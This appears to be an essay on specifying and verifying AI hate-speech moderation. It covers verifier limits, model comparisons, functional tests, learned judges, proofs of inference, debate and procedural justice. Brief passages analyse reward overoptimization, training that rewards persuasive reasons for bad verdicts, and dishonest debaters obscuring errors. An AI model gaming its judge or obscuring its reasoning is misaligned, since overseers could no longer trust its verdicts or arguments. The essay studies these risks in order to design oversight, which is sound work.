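*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a general result about such cases. A task has an input *x* and an output *y*, which in moderation would be a post and a verdict. The paper divides the information missing from *x* into resolvable context, which is facts someone could supply (such as who wrote the post), and unresolvable context, which has no single correct value (such as an evaluator's taste). The quantity δᵤ is the share of the uncertainty about *y* that remains once all the resolvable context is known and that depends on the evaluator.

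According to the proposition, if δᵤ is above zero, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. A verifier is a program that takes *x* and *y* as input and returns yes or no. Suppose one evaluator accepts only "remove" for the drag performer's post and another accepts only "keep". The verifier must return the same answer about "remove" for both evaluators, so it is wrong for one of them.

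The proposition assumes that the verifier has no information about which evaluator it is working for, that each evaluator is right by their own standards, and that the verifier has to satisfy all of them. Most importantly, it assumes that some disagreement would remain even with full information, so it cannot be evidence that people disagree in this way about hate speech.

The proposition also needs another condition, because its proof assumes that people who produce different outputs must also accept different ones. Suppose two people would each write a different birthday poem but accept either one. Their tastes affect which poem gets written, so δᵤ is positive, but a verifier that accepts only those two poems makes no mistakes. The result is correct if we require evaluators to differ in what they accept. Moderation meets this requirement when each evaluator thinks that exactly one verdict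 is right and they do not always choose the same one.

With that repair the theorem is sound but limited. Like Young's theorem about harm, it does not establish how often the problem arises, which only annotation studies can do. It also need not apply to a verifier that knows whose standards to use, which could, for example, certify only that a verdict was correct according to a particular panel.

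### Agreement among models

A platform that lets a model settle these disputes still has to choose the model. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They built most of the sentences from a template such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", sometimes followed by a call to act. They varied one part at a time to test each system on the same insult aimed at different groups. They deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech.

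Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API, a long-established toxicity detector, to 0.943 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral. The table gives six systems' average scores for attacks on two of the groups.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
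| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 |

The overall averages are weaker evidence than they look because the scores do not all measure the same thing. Some are a system's confidence that a sentence breaks a rule, while others are ratings of how hateful it is. Two systems with different averages might remove the same posts if each had a suitable cut-off. Differences between groups are more informative. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians higher than DeepSeek did but scored attacks on "woke people" much lower, so neither system was stricter for every group.

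A low score is not necessarily a mistake. Under most platforms' rules, religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" is not. Without a definition, each system had to rely on the policy it had learned in training, so the results partly reflect differences between those policies. Some sentences also used "all" and others "some", a distinction that decides many cases under Meta's rules but might not matter under another company's.

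*Policy Over Purpose* tested four models built for moderation, four general-purpose models, and Perspective API on 300 real posts containing one of three slurs, for Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the researchers took the majority's view of whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Over all three slurs, Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the slur against women, and close to zero or negative for nearly every system on the slur against Black people.

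About 59 per cent of the uses were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers had added definitions to their prompts. WildGuard, a moderation model, treated every reclaimed use as harmful and was right 37 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and the researchers had to interpret its "harmful request" flag to mean "derogatory".

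Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Four systems moved closer to the community's labels and two moved further away, but the explanations began to repeat the prompt's vocabulary whichever verdict the model gave. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the slur against Black people was *derogatory*. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient towards reclaimed uses and, to a lesser extent, towards derogatory ones.

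Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Tonneau and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.1, on their tweets. It found most of the hateful ones, but only by also flagging a great many that were not hateful. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) reports 69.0 per cent accuracy for models with the usual safety training and 64.1 per cent for "uncensored" ones. All of them struggled with irony, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, and newer models may well understand irony better. Whether they would agree more with people depends on why the older models disagreed.

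### Error, missing context and disagreement

A model and a person can disagree about a post for at least three reasons. The model may have misunderstood something that informed people agree on, the text may leave out a fact that would settle the matter, or informed people may themselves disagree.

Some of the failures are plainly model errors. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, older classifiers often confused quoting a hateful remark with making one, and swearing with no protected target accounted for 38 per cent of the tweets they scored as most hateful. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

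GPT-5.1's false alarms are harder to interpret. The annotators applied Twitter's policy, which covers incitement to violence and direct attacks on protected groups. GPT-5.1's prompt used a broader definition that included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. If the model flagged a tweet that was mildly hostile to immigrants, it may have followed its prompt and still been counted as wrong. Some of its apparent errors could therefore come from the difference between the two specifications.

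Missing context affects people as well as models. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators saw only the text of each tweet. Their agreement was 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere in the world, 0.64 for tweets from the United States and 0.63 for tweets from India. Different people labelled each set, but one plausible explanation for the gap is that people understand their own country's references and insults better.

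In *Policy Over Purpose*, community members labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to their group, but only the longer prompt told the models to assume this. So when a model given the basic prompt called a slur derogatory, its label may have been reasonable without that assumption. Even a more capable model given the basic prompt could only guess whether the author belonged to the group.

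The same posts provide some evidence of real disagreement. All the annotators came from the community concerned and assumed the same thing about the author, but they still did not always agree. Telling them who was speaking removed one source of uncertainty but left others, such as who was listening and the speaker's relationship to them, so more information might reduce even these disagreements.

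None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. A researcher could estimate this by asking the same people to label a set of posts three times, first from the text alone, then from the text again a few weeks later, and finally with full details of the author, audience and circumstances. Changes between the first two rounds would mostly be slips. If agreement rose in the third round, missing context had caused some of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement would be the best available estimate of how often informed people really differ, and a model's errors on the posts where people agreed could be attributed to the model.

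### Whether most posts are easy

These disagreements arguably concern a small minority of posts, since most posts are easy to classify. In Tonneau and colleagues' random samples, only 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, and annotators agreed most on the most extreme ones. Studies that select provocative posts, as Ross and colleagues did using hashtags, exaggerate how often people would disagree about posts in an ordinary feed.

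This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no moderation decision has a right answer. It is less helpful for certifying hate-speech moderation, because the disagreement is concentrated among the posts that such a certificate is supposed to be about. Tonneau and colleagues sorted 423 hateful tweets by how many of the three annotators had called them hateful:

| Annotators who chose "hateful" | Tweets |
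|---|---|
| One | 169 |
| Two | 151 |
| All three | 103 |

Annotators agreed unanimously on only about a quarter of the tweets labeled hateful. The 169 tweets with a single vote had no majority for "hateful", so their final label must have come from a discussion among the annotators or from the lead researcher, who reviewed every tweet that anyone had flagged. These proportions are approximate because the researchers sorted only 423 of the 706 hateful tweets in the full samples for the eight languages, and they do not explain why. The table may also understate the disagreement, because it leaves out tweets that one annotator called hateful but ended up with another label.

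Although hateful tweets were a small share of the total, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people posted about 225,000 of them in the eight languages that day. If a panel of three would have disagreed about three-quarters of them, that makes about 170,000 disputed posts a day.

Borderline posts matter even more for a classifier because hate speech is rare. Out of 100,000 tweets, about 290 would be hateful. If a classifier caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would remove 261 hateful tweets and 997 others, so about four in five of its removals would be mistakes according to the labels. Many of those 997 would probably be the offensive tweets that annotators find hardest to separate from hateful ones, and a different panel might have approved some of the removals.

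The objection is stronger for narrower categories. Once annotators had settled that a tweet was hateful, two of them agreed fairly well on whether it was also violent, with a kappa of 0.65. A platform could make a more credible claim about catching explicit calls to kill members of a group than about catching hate speech in general. But the posts that users appeal are unlikely to be a random sample. People rarely contest the removal of a call to murder and have much more reason to contest a decision like the one about the drag performer, on which a panel might well split 3–2.

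## Partial specifications and learned judges

Moderators who split 3–2 over the drag performer's post would still agree about many of the platform's duties, such as blocking files that a court has ruled illegal and answering appeals on time. A platform could write these down as a partial specification, a checkable condition that covers only some of what people want. It could also train or prompt a model to imitate its moderators' verdicts and check its classifier against this learned judge. Either way, formal checks would cover more of moderation than El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest, without anyone having to define hate speech.

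### Duties that a program can check

| Duty | What a program checks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Block known illegal files | No uploaded file's fingerprint is close to one on the list | Files that nobody has judged yet |
| Treat the same post alike | Identical texts get identical verdicts | Whether the verdict is right |
| Give a reason | Every removal names a rule in the published policy | Whether the post breaks that rule |
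| Meet deadlines | The time between report and decision is below the limit | The content of the decision |

Checks like these would catch real failures. For months Meta enforced a policy that it had published only in American English, and a program that compared the published versions would have found the discrepancy. Engineers still have to make some choices, such as how to define "the same post". If the classifier can read profiles, perhaps the performer and a stranger who types the same words should get different verdicts.

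### Functional tests

A partial specification can also cover some of the verdicts. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, which tests a program's abilities one at a time with inputs chosen for each. They drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate to list 59 abilities a hate-speech classifier might need. They kept 29, such as recognising a threat, a misspelt insult, or a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Their 3,728 short test cases include harmless posts that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants", so a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong.

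Five annotators labelled each HateCheck case, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.93, whereas Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators reached only 0.50 on real tweets. The difference is largely by design, because HateCheck specifies the part of the task that people find easy. Röttger and colleagues left out abilities that lacked broad consensus among their interviewees and in the literature, including the handling of humour, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". They also dropped every case on which fewer than four annotators chose the intended label, along with all the cases built from the same templates.

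Earlier classifiers failed even that part. In December 2020, Perspective API correctly classified only 3.8 per cent of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". Today's language models do much better, but, as Röttger and colleagues warned, passing a test still shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

HateCheck includes 81 reclaimed uses of slurs, all labelled harmless. The sentences do not identify their writers, so the labels depend on an assumption about who is speaking. Someone else could post some of them as mockery. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits these tests because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

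Other tests need no labels. The tester makes a change *t* that should not affect the verdict, and checks that

*M*(*x*) = *M*(*t*(*x*)).

Röttger and colleagues' templates put the names of seven groups into otherwise identical sentences. One classifier correctly labelled 35 per cent of the cases that mentioned women, and between 69 and 74 per cent for each of the other groups. This difference shows that something is wrong, even without a theory of hate speech.

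However, somebody has to choose *t*. Meta's policy prohibits "Catholics are mentally ill" but allows "Gay people are mentally ill." A classifier that followed the policy perfectly would fail a test that swapped the two groups, so a regulator who required that test would be taking a side in the dispute over Meta's exception.

### Splitting the judgement into questions

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises anyone or threatens harm, whether the writer endorses the message instead of quoting it or joking, and whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked. The model answers each question separately and is never asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree then converts the ten answers into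 a verdict.

The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the checklist raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck, compared with asking directly whether a post was hate speech. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist did better than the direct question in 34 of 35 comparisons. Fine-tuning a model on a collection's own labels gave the best results on that collection. On the largest collection, the same Mistral model scored 0.91 with fine-tuning and 0.84 with the checklist. When fine-tuned models were tested on other collections, the results were mixed.

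Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 patterns, so a platform could publish the tree's decision for every one. An engineer could also prove, for instance, that changing the answer about threats from "no" to "yes" never turns a removal into a "keep". Such a proof would formally verify the rule that combines the answers, but the answers would still come from a language model. In one of Girón and colleagues' examples, the model answered "yes" to the question about slurs because the post contained the word "lunatics".

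Girón and colleagues chose not to write the combining rule by hand because they thought a fixed rule "would impose a normative definition" at odds with some collections' labels. Their trees learn the rule from labels instead, and so inherit the annotators' standards. A platform has less reason to avoid a fixed rule, since it has to impose some definition anyway.

The checklist also helps to locate disagreements, though it doesn't settle them. Two moderators might agree that the performer's post contains a slur and no threat, and disagree only about whether a gay reader would reasonably feel attacked. Girón and colleagues discuss a post that annotators had labelled harmless. It complains that some people are dirty, in what looks like African American English, and uses a form of the slur for Black people that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The researchers call the label a clear misannotation.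 But if the writer was Black, the annotators may have been right, and asking whether the post contains a slur would not reveal that.

### Translating a policy into logic

Some tools turn a written policy into logical formulas. Amazon sells one called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as a company's rules on parental leave. A language model extracts variables and rules from it, and the customer reviews them. When a chatbot answers a question about leave, a language model translates the answer into values for those variables. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests whether the answer is consistent with the rules. Amazon advertises up to 99 per cent accuracy.

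Meta's rule on allegations of mental illness would suit such a tool well, because it is already close to a formula. If the classifier returned "keep" for "Catholics are mentally ill", the solver would correctly report that this output contradicts the rule.

People could still dispute the translation, though. Someone has to decide whether "gender" in the rule includes gender identity, and whether a post saying "Catholics need their heads examined" alleges mental illness or is an ordinary insult. Amazon's service can report that a text is too ambiguous to translate, which is sensible for questions about leave because the employee can then ask a manager. A moderation platform would have to send ambiguous posts to a person, and these posts would include many of those that users appeal.

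### A bad classifier that passes

A classifier can meet all these conditions and still be terrible. Consider one that blocks files on the illegal list and handles text as follows:

1. Correct the spelling and replace the name of any protected group with the word "group".
2. If the result matches a HateCheck case treated in the same way, return that case's label.
3. Otherwise, scramble the text into a number by a fixed formula, and remove the post if the number is even.
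4. For each removal, cite the rule against hateful conduct.

A moderation system could give identical posts identical verdicts, keep the same verdict when a word is misspelled or one group is swapped for another, score perfectly on HateCheck, give a reason for every removal and meet every deadline. The same system could still remove about half of all posts outside HateCheck at random.

A regulator would soon notice and add a test of accuracy on ordinary posts. Each added test rules out more bad classifiers, so it is worth adding them. But people tend to leave disputed posts out of the tests because they cannot agree on the labels. If the tests leave out 20 unrelated posts, a classifier could label those posts in any of 2²⁰ (more than a million) ways and still pass every test.

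### Models that stand in for people

A learned judge has no such gaps, because it returns a verdict on any post. One common kind is the reward model, which developers use to train chatbots. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the model's scores, *r*, to fit their choices, usually by assuming that

Pr(people prefer *a* to *b*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

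If *a* scores two points more than *b*, the model predicts that people will choose *a* 88 per cent of the time. In moderation, the two answers might be "keep" and "remove". If 60 per cent of people prefer "remove", its score is about 0.4 points higher, whether everyone was hesitant or two camps were each quite certain.

A platform can also give a language model the policy as a prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt*, by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025), contrasts this with the older method, in which annotators label thousands of posts and a classifier learns the policy from the labels. With a prompt, a platform that wanted to change its rule on allegations of mental illness could edit one sentence instead of relabelling its data.

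OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a policy and a post and return a verdict with reasons. The method still uses human labels. OpenAI trained the internal tool on which the models are based by rewarding it for "mirroring correct judgments from human experts". It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than the new models.

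OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, in a test that applied several policies at once, the larger model matched the reference labels for all of them on 46.3 per cent of inputs. This measure is demanding, since a model that was right about 86 per cent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get the same score. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may score higher, but the score would still measure agreement with somebody's labels.

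Palla and colleagues make a similar point about prompts in general, noting that people often test whether a prompt conveys the policy by comparing the model's verdicts with human ones. They also cite studies in which changing capitalization or spacing, or replacing paragraphs with bullet points, affected how well models performed, although no moderator would think such changes altered the policy.

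A specification needs to be both precise and endorsed, but policy prompts separate these qualities. People can read and endorse the policy, but its text alone does not determine a verdict on every post. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the text and the model's weights together determine every verdict, but nobody has endorsed the weights. When the developer replaces the model, some verdicts will change even if the policy's wording does not. Reading the model's reasons helps only a little, since OpenAI warns that they may not reflect the policy the model was given.

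### Proving that the judge approved

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system that proves a committed reward model produced a given score. Like zkLLM, it uses sumcheck and table lookup, but it also ties the score to a particular request, model version and set of numerical settings. Without these ties, a proof of inference can be attached to the wrong case. In their tests on two small models, an ordinary proof stayed valid after they substituted another request or another model's commitment, while a version of their system rejected every such substitution.

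A complete proof took 50 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters reading 256 tokens, and 206 seconds for one with 8 billion reading 512. An auditor can check a proof in two to five seconds. Written for moderation, the statement would be:

*There exist weights w such that Commit(w) = c and J_w(x, y) ≥ τ.*

Here *J* is the judge, *x* the post, *y* the classifier's verdict and τ the score that counts as approval. The platform has proved that the judge approves the verdict. Like a proof of training, this proof stays valid whatever mistakes the judge learned from its annotators. Liao and colleagues write that their system does not certify the reward model as fair, unbiased or robust to reward hacking (exploiting a model's flaws to get a high score).

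The proof also has two technical gaps. It starts from the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it does not establish that those numbers came from the post in dispute. It also applies to an integer copy of the judge, not the original. Across 12 settings with 200 comparisons each, the copy preferred the same answer as the original in 93.5 to 99 per cent of comparisons.

### From the judge to people

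Suppose a classifier differs from the judge on 1 per cent of posts, and the judge differs on 10 per cent from the verdict people agreed on for each post, such as a panel's majority. How often does the classifier differ from the human verdict?

With two possible verdicts, the classifier differs from people when exactly one of these disagreements occurs. If both occur on the same post, they cancel out. The answer depends on how much they overlap:

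- If the classifier departs from the judge only where the judge is at odds with people, it differs from people on 10 − 1 = 9 per cent of posts.
- If the disagreements never coincide, it differs from people on 10 + 1 = 11 per cent.
- If they are independent, the figure is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 90 = 10.8 per cent.

A cryptographic proof can cover only the 1 per cent disagreement between the classifier and the judge. In principle, the platform could run both models on a million posts and prove the count, though proving the judge's scores at 50 seconds each would take one machine about 19 months. The judge's 10 per cent disagreement with the panel has to be measured by asking people. If the panel labels 1,000 posts, Hoeffding's margin at 95 per cent confidence is 4.3 points, so the judge's true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 5.7 to 14.3 per cent. The classifier could then disagree with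 the panel on anywhere from 4.7 to 15.3 per cent of posts. Perfecting the proof would narrow that range by at most two points.

Both percentages must also be measured on the same posts. Hateful posts are so rare on an ordinary feed that a judge differing from people on 10 per cent of posts would do worse than a program that kept everything. The 10 per cent must therefore come from a harder set, such as appealed posts. A platform might quote it beside a 1 per cent disagreement between classifier and judge measured on the whole feed. But if one post in 200 were appealed, the classifier could contradict the judge on every appealed post and still agree with it on more than 99 per cent of the feed.

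### Optimising against the judge

These figures hold only while the posts stay the same, but people who want to publish abuse will look for posts that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one hateful draft in ten. If the results are independent, someone who writes 20 drafts has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one passes. Followers see only the draft that passed, so the judge was wrong about every hateful post they see, even though its error rate on hateful drafts overall is still 10 per cent.

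Training can have a similar effect. If a classifier returns only "keep" or "remove", optimising it to score well with the judge mostly teaches it to copy the judge, including its mistakes, and the classifier's verdicts end up differing from people's on about 10 per cent of posts. The danger is greater if the classifier also writes reasons and the judge scores them, because training can then reward persuasive reasons for bad verdicts.

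Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effects of optimising against a learned judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the small ones. The scores given by the small models kept rising, while the score given by the large model rose at first and then fell. A platform can limit the damage by stopping early or by collecting new human labels for the posts that the optimised system produces, but then it has to keep paying for the human judgement that the learned judge was supposed to replace.

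### Debate

A platform might instead consult people directly, if it needed to ask them few enough questions. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats debate as a form of interactive proof, the family of methods that includes sumcheck. The paper considers a long computation that requires human judgement at many steps. One system writes out every step and its result, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and a person judges only that step.

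An appeal might take 500 small judgements to decide properly, about the meaning of the post, the writer's history and how each reader replied. If the first system misreports the 212th, its opponent can point to that judgement, and a person answers one question instead of 500. If the first system reported every judgement honestly, every challenge fails. Verde's referee saves work similarly, by repeating only the operation on which two providers differ. "Doubly efficient" means that the human judge has little to do and the honest system needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

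The guarantee depends on how the theory represents human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this judgement as an oracle, a fixed source that answers any question. Where people's answers vary, the oracle returns yes with a fixed probability. The guarantee also requires that the outcome not be too sensitive to small errors in those probabilities.

Moderation can easily violate that last condition. Suppose the rule is to remove a post if more than half of a community would call it hateful. If 70 per cent would, polling a few dozen randomly chosen members is usually enough to show it, but if 50.1 per cent would, it takes about a million. Debate would therefore work worst on the posts that divide people most evenly.

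The honest system must also be able to find the false step. A dishonest system might split its argument so that nobody can identify which part contains the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem.

Even if all this works, the result is what the chosen people would conclude by the chosen method. This improves on a learned judge, which only imitates people and can be wrong about what they would conclude. But a panel of gay performers and a panel drawn from the general public would be different oracles, so debates before them could reach opposite verdicts on the performer's post even if neither debate contained an error.

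### Could AI write the specification?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues limit verifiable computing to what can be "humanly" specified, and that qualifier looks harder to defend now than it did in March 2025. An AI system that can produce 17 million lines of formal proof could presumably produce a million-line definition of hate speech. This considerably weakens the objection that such a definition would be too long for people to write, though they would still have to endorse it.

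Hardly anyone would read a million-line definition of hate speech. People could try it on a sample of posts, but their evidence would then be agreement on those posts, as with a learned judge. One advantage of a written definition is that the AI system could also prove short statements about it, such as that it always treats insults to Catholics and to Muslims alike. People would read the statements and computers would check the proofs. The Riemann proof worked this way, but the two lines people read were the whole theorem. Readable principles about hate speech would be another partial specification, and the million lines would determine how disputed posts were classified, in ways nobody had examined.

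AI could help more by showing people what they disagree about. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that nobody knows how preferences about moderation are distributed. An AI system could interview thousands of users, draft a definition for each camp, and find the posts that the definitions classify differently. Some camps might discover that they hardly disagree.

People without a settled view may adopt whatever definition the system proposes, in which case their endorsement would be poor evidence that it captures what they think. Researchers could test for this by giving similar groups drafts from different AI systems. If each group endorsed the draft it was given, the endorsements would be very weak evidence of people's own views.

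A sufficiently capable AI system might know better than people which posts are hateful, but people would need a way to check its judgment. In mathematics, they can accept a surprising result from an AI system because a separate program checks the proof. If an AI system's definition of hate speech contradicted nearly everyone about the performer's post, no comparable check could show whether the system had noticed something people had missed or had made a mistake. Its arguments might persuade people, but that wouldn't show the system was right, because clever bad arguments can also be persuasive.

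An extremely detailed definition can also fit one set of circumstances so closely that it fails in any other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this problem "hypertelia", a term from biology for organs that have grown beyond their usefulness, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. A million lines fitted to this year's slang would start to go wrong as soon as another community reclaimed a word. An AI system could revise them every week, but few users would examine and endorse each new version. They would have to let someone else approve the revisions, and the drag performer would want a say in choosing that person.

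## Specifying the procedure instead of the outcome

If people who disagree about slurs have to let someone else decide, they can at least specify how that person decides. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend this, using criminal punishment as their model. Democracies cannot specify the right sentence for every offender, but they limit judges' power through laws about punishment and constitutions that govern changes to those laws.

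For moderation, the proposal calls for a specified procedure, a precise rule for reaching a contested decision that does not state what the decision must be. For example, the rule might be to draw five moderators at random and remove the post if at least three of them vote to remove it. As a predicate this is

*y* = *R*(*v*₁, …, *v*₅),

where *v*₁ to *v*₅ are the votes and *R* is majority rule. A computer can check it easily. As in the statement about the classifier, *y\**, the verdict the platform ought to have reached, does not appear. A proof that the platform followed the rule will therefore satisfy the drag performer only if a verdict reached in this way is likely to be right, or deserves acceptance for some other reason.

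### A cake, a trial and a bet

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just outcome.

In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair outcome would be and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. For example, if several people want to divide a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. The cutter then gets the largest possible share by cutting equal pieces.

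A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this. Even a properly conducted trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for the outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that they must actually make the bets, so a person may not take someone else's money just because they could have won it by betting.

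If moderation were like betting, proving that the platform followed a fair procedure would also prove that its decision was normatively correct. If moderation is more like a trial, the proof shows only that the decision came from a process that tends to reach the right result.

Some moderation tasks, such as blocking every exact copy of a file on a list, are like dividing the cake, because everyone can state the right outcome and a simple program achieves it. Deciding whether a post calls for an attack on a mosque is more like a trial, because informed people would mostly agree on the answer, but a tired panel could get it wrong.

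The performer's post is harder to classify. Suppose 60 per cent of the platform's moderators would remove it. A random panel of five would then vote to remove it 68 per cent of the time, and two panels drawn separately would reach opposite verdicts 43 per cent of the time. Under pure procedural justice, either verdict would be correct as long as a panel had reached it fairly, but few people think about slurs that way. The performer would say that a panel that removed the post had made a mistake, and someone who finds the word intolerable would say the same of a panel that kept it. A panel of 101 would vote to remove the post about 98 per cent of the time, but the performer would still think the removal was wrong.

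Rawls also describes an intermediate case, "quasi-pure" procedural justice. His theory often allows a range of laws, and any law within that range is just if a legislature has enacted it in the way a just constitution authorises.

This seems the best fit for disputed moderation rules. A platform could rule out some policies from the start, such as allowing calls for massacres or banning all posts by gay users, and let a fair procedure choose among the rest. People who lost the vote would still have a reason to accept the result. If the chosen rule allowed self-referential slurs, deciding whether a particular post was self-referential would be more like a trial again, and a panel could get it wrong.

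On this view, a sound procedure can justify an outcome only within limits. Someone has to specify those limits, and people can disagree about this partial specification too.

### What a platform can prove about its procedure

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, examined how governments and companies could prove that they make automated decisions by consistent rules. They call this property procedural regularity, and describe four guarantees that computer science can provide:

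- The decision-maker used the same rule in every case.
- It fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choices.

Even if a decision-maker publishes its rule, people may wonder whether it used that rule in their case. Kroll and colleagues propose that the decision-maker publish commitments to the rule, the inputs and the decision, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule produces that decision from those inputs. If someone later challenges the decision, a court can order the decision-maker to reveal the rule and inputs, and check that they match the commitments. If the decision-maker refuses, the court can assume that the withheld information would count against it.

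An appeal to a panel might work like this:

1. Before the appeal arrives, the platform commits to the voting rule and to a numbered list of 1,000 eligible moderators.
2. The platform and the user together draw five names at random.
3. Each moderator commits to a vote before seeing the others' votes.
4. The moderators reveal their votes, and the platform proves that the verdict follows from them.

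The draw needs care because a platform that controlled it could change the result. If the platform secretly convened four panels on the performer's post and reported whichever decision it preferred, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one panel would vote to keep the post, compared with 32 per cent for a single panel.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust each other can generate a random number together. For instance, the platform picks 417 and publishes a commitment to it. The user then picks 806, and the platform reveals its number. The two numbers add up to 1,223, and the last three digits select moderator 223. They repeat this for the other places. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot steer the result. The platform could still refuse to reveal a number when it disliked the outcome, so the rule should treat a refusal as losing the appeal.

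These guarantees would prevent real abuses. A user could be confident that the platform had not made up a rule for their case, packed the panel after reading the appeal, or miscounted the votes. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that regular procedures do not guarantee good policy.

### Voting on food donations

El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, a system for choosing who receives donated food, as an example of specified governance. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes the project's early stages at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. A donation could go to any of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and employees.

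Few people would want to rank hundreds of organisations every time a shop had bread left over, so models of the voters do it instead:

1. Each voter either lets the software learn a model of their preferences or writes one.
2. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients.
3. The software combines the rankings by the Borda rule, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) recounts. An option gets more points the higher it stands in each ranking, and the option with the most points comes first.

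Suppose four pantries are ranked, with four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. A volunteer's model ranks them A, B, C, D, while a donor's and a recipient's models both rank them B, A, C, D. B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points and A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the food goes to B.

If the volunteer dishonestly rewrites the model to put B last, B's total falls to 9 and the food goes to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same rankings to show how voters can manipulate the Borda rule. When told of this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century Frenchman the rule is named after, is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

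In both cases the software could prove that it had added up the points correctly, but not that the volunteer's model represented what the volunteer thought. Even an honest voter's learned model may be wrong about a choice the voter never considered.

A voting procedure also suits decisions about food donations better than decisions about slurs. Several pantries would usually be acceptable recipients, and one that loses today can receive the next donation. But if a platform removes the performer's post, it cannot make up for that by keeping somebody else's post next week.

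Tournesol, a project Hoang is affiliated with, takes a similar approach to recommending online videos, using volunteers' comparisons of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that such systems need several separate specifications, including ones for how to verify participants, how far to trust them, how to infer their unstated preferences and how to combine the results securely.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

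Community Notes applies a specified procedure on a much larger scale. Users of the social network X write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees. Meta has modelled its own programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages. Neither programme determines whether hate speech is removed, but X's shows what people can check about a large public procedure.

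The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

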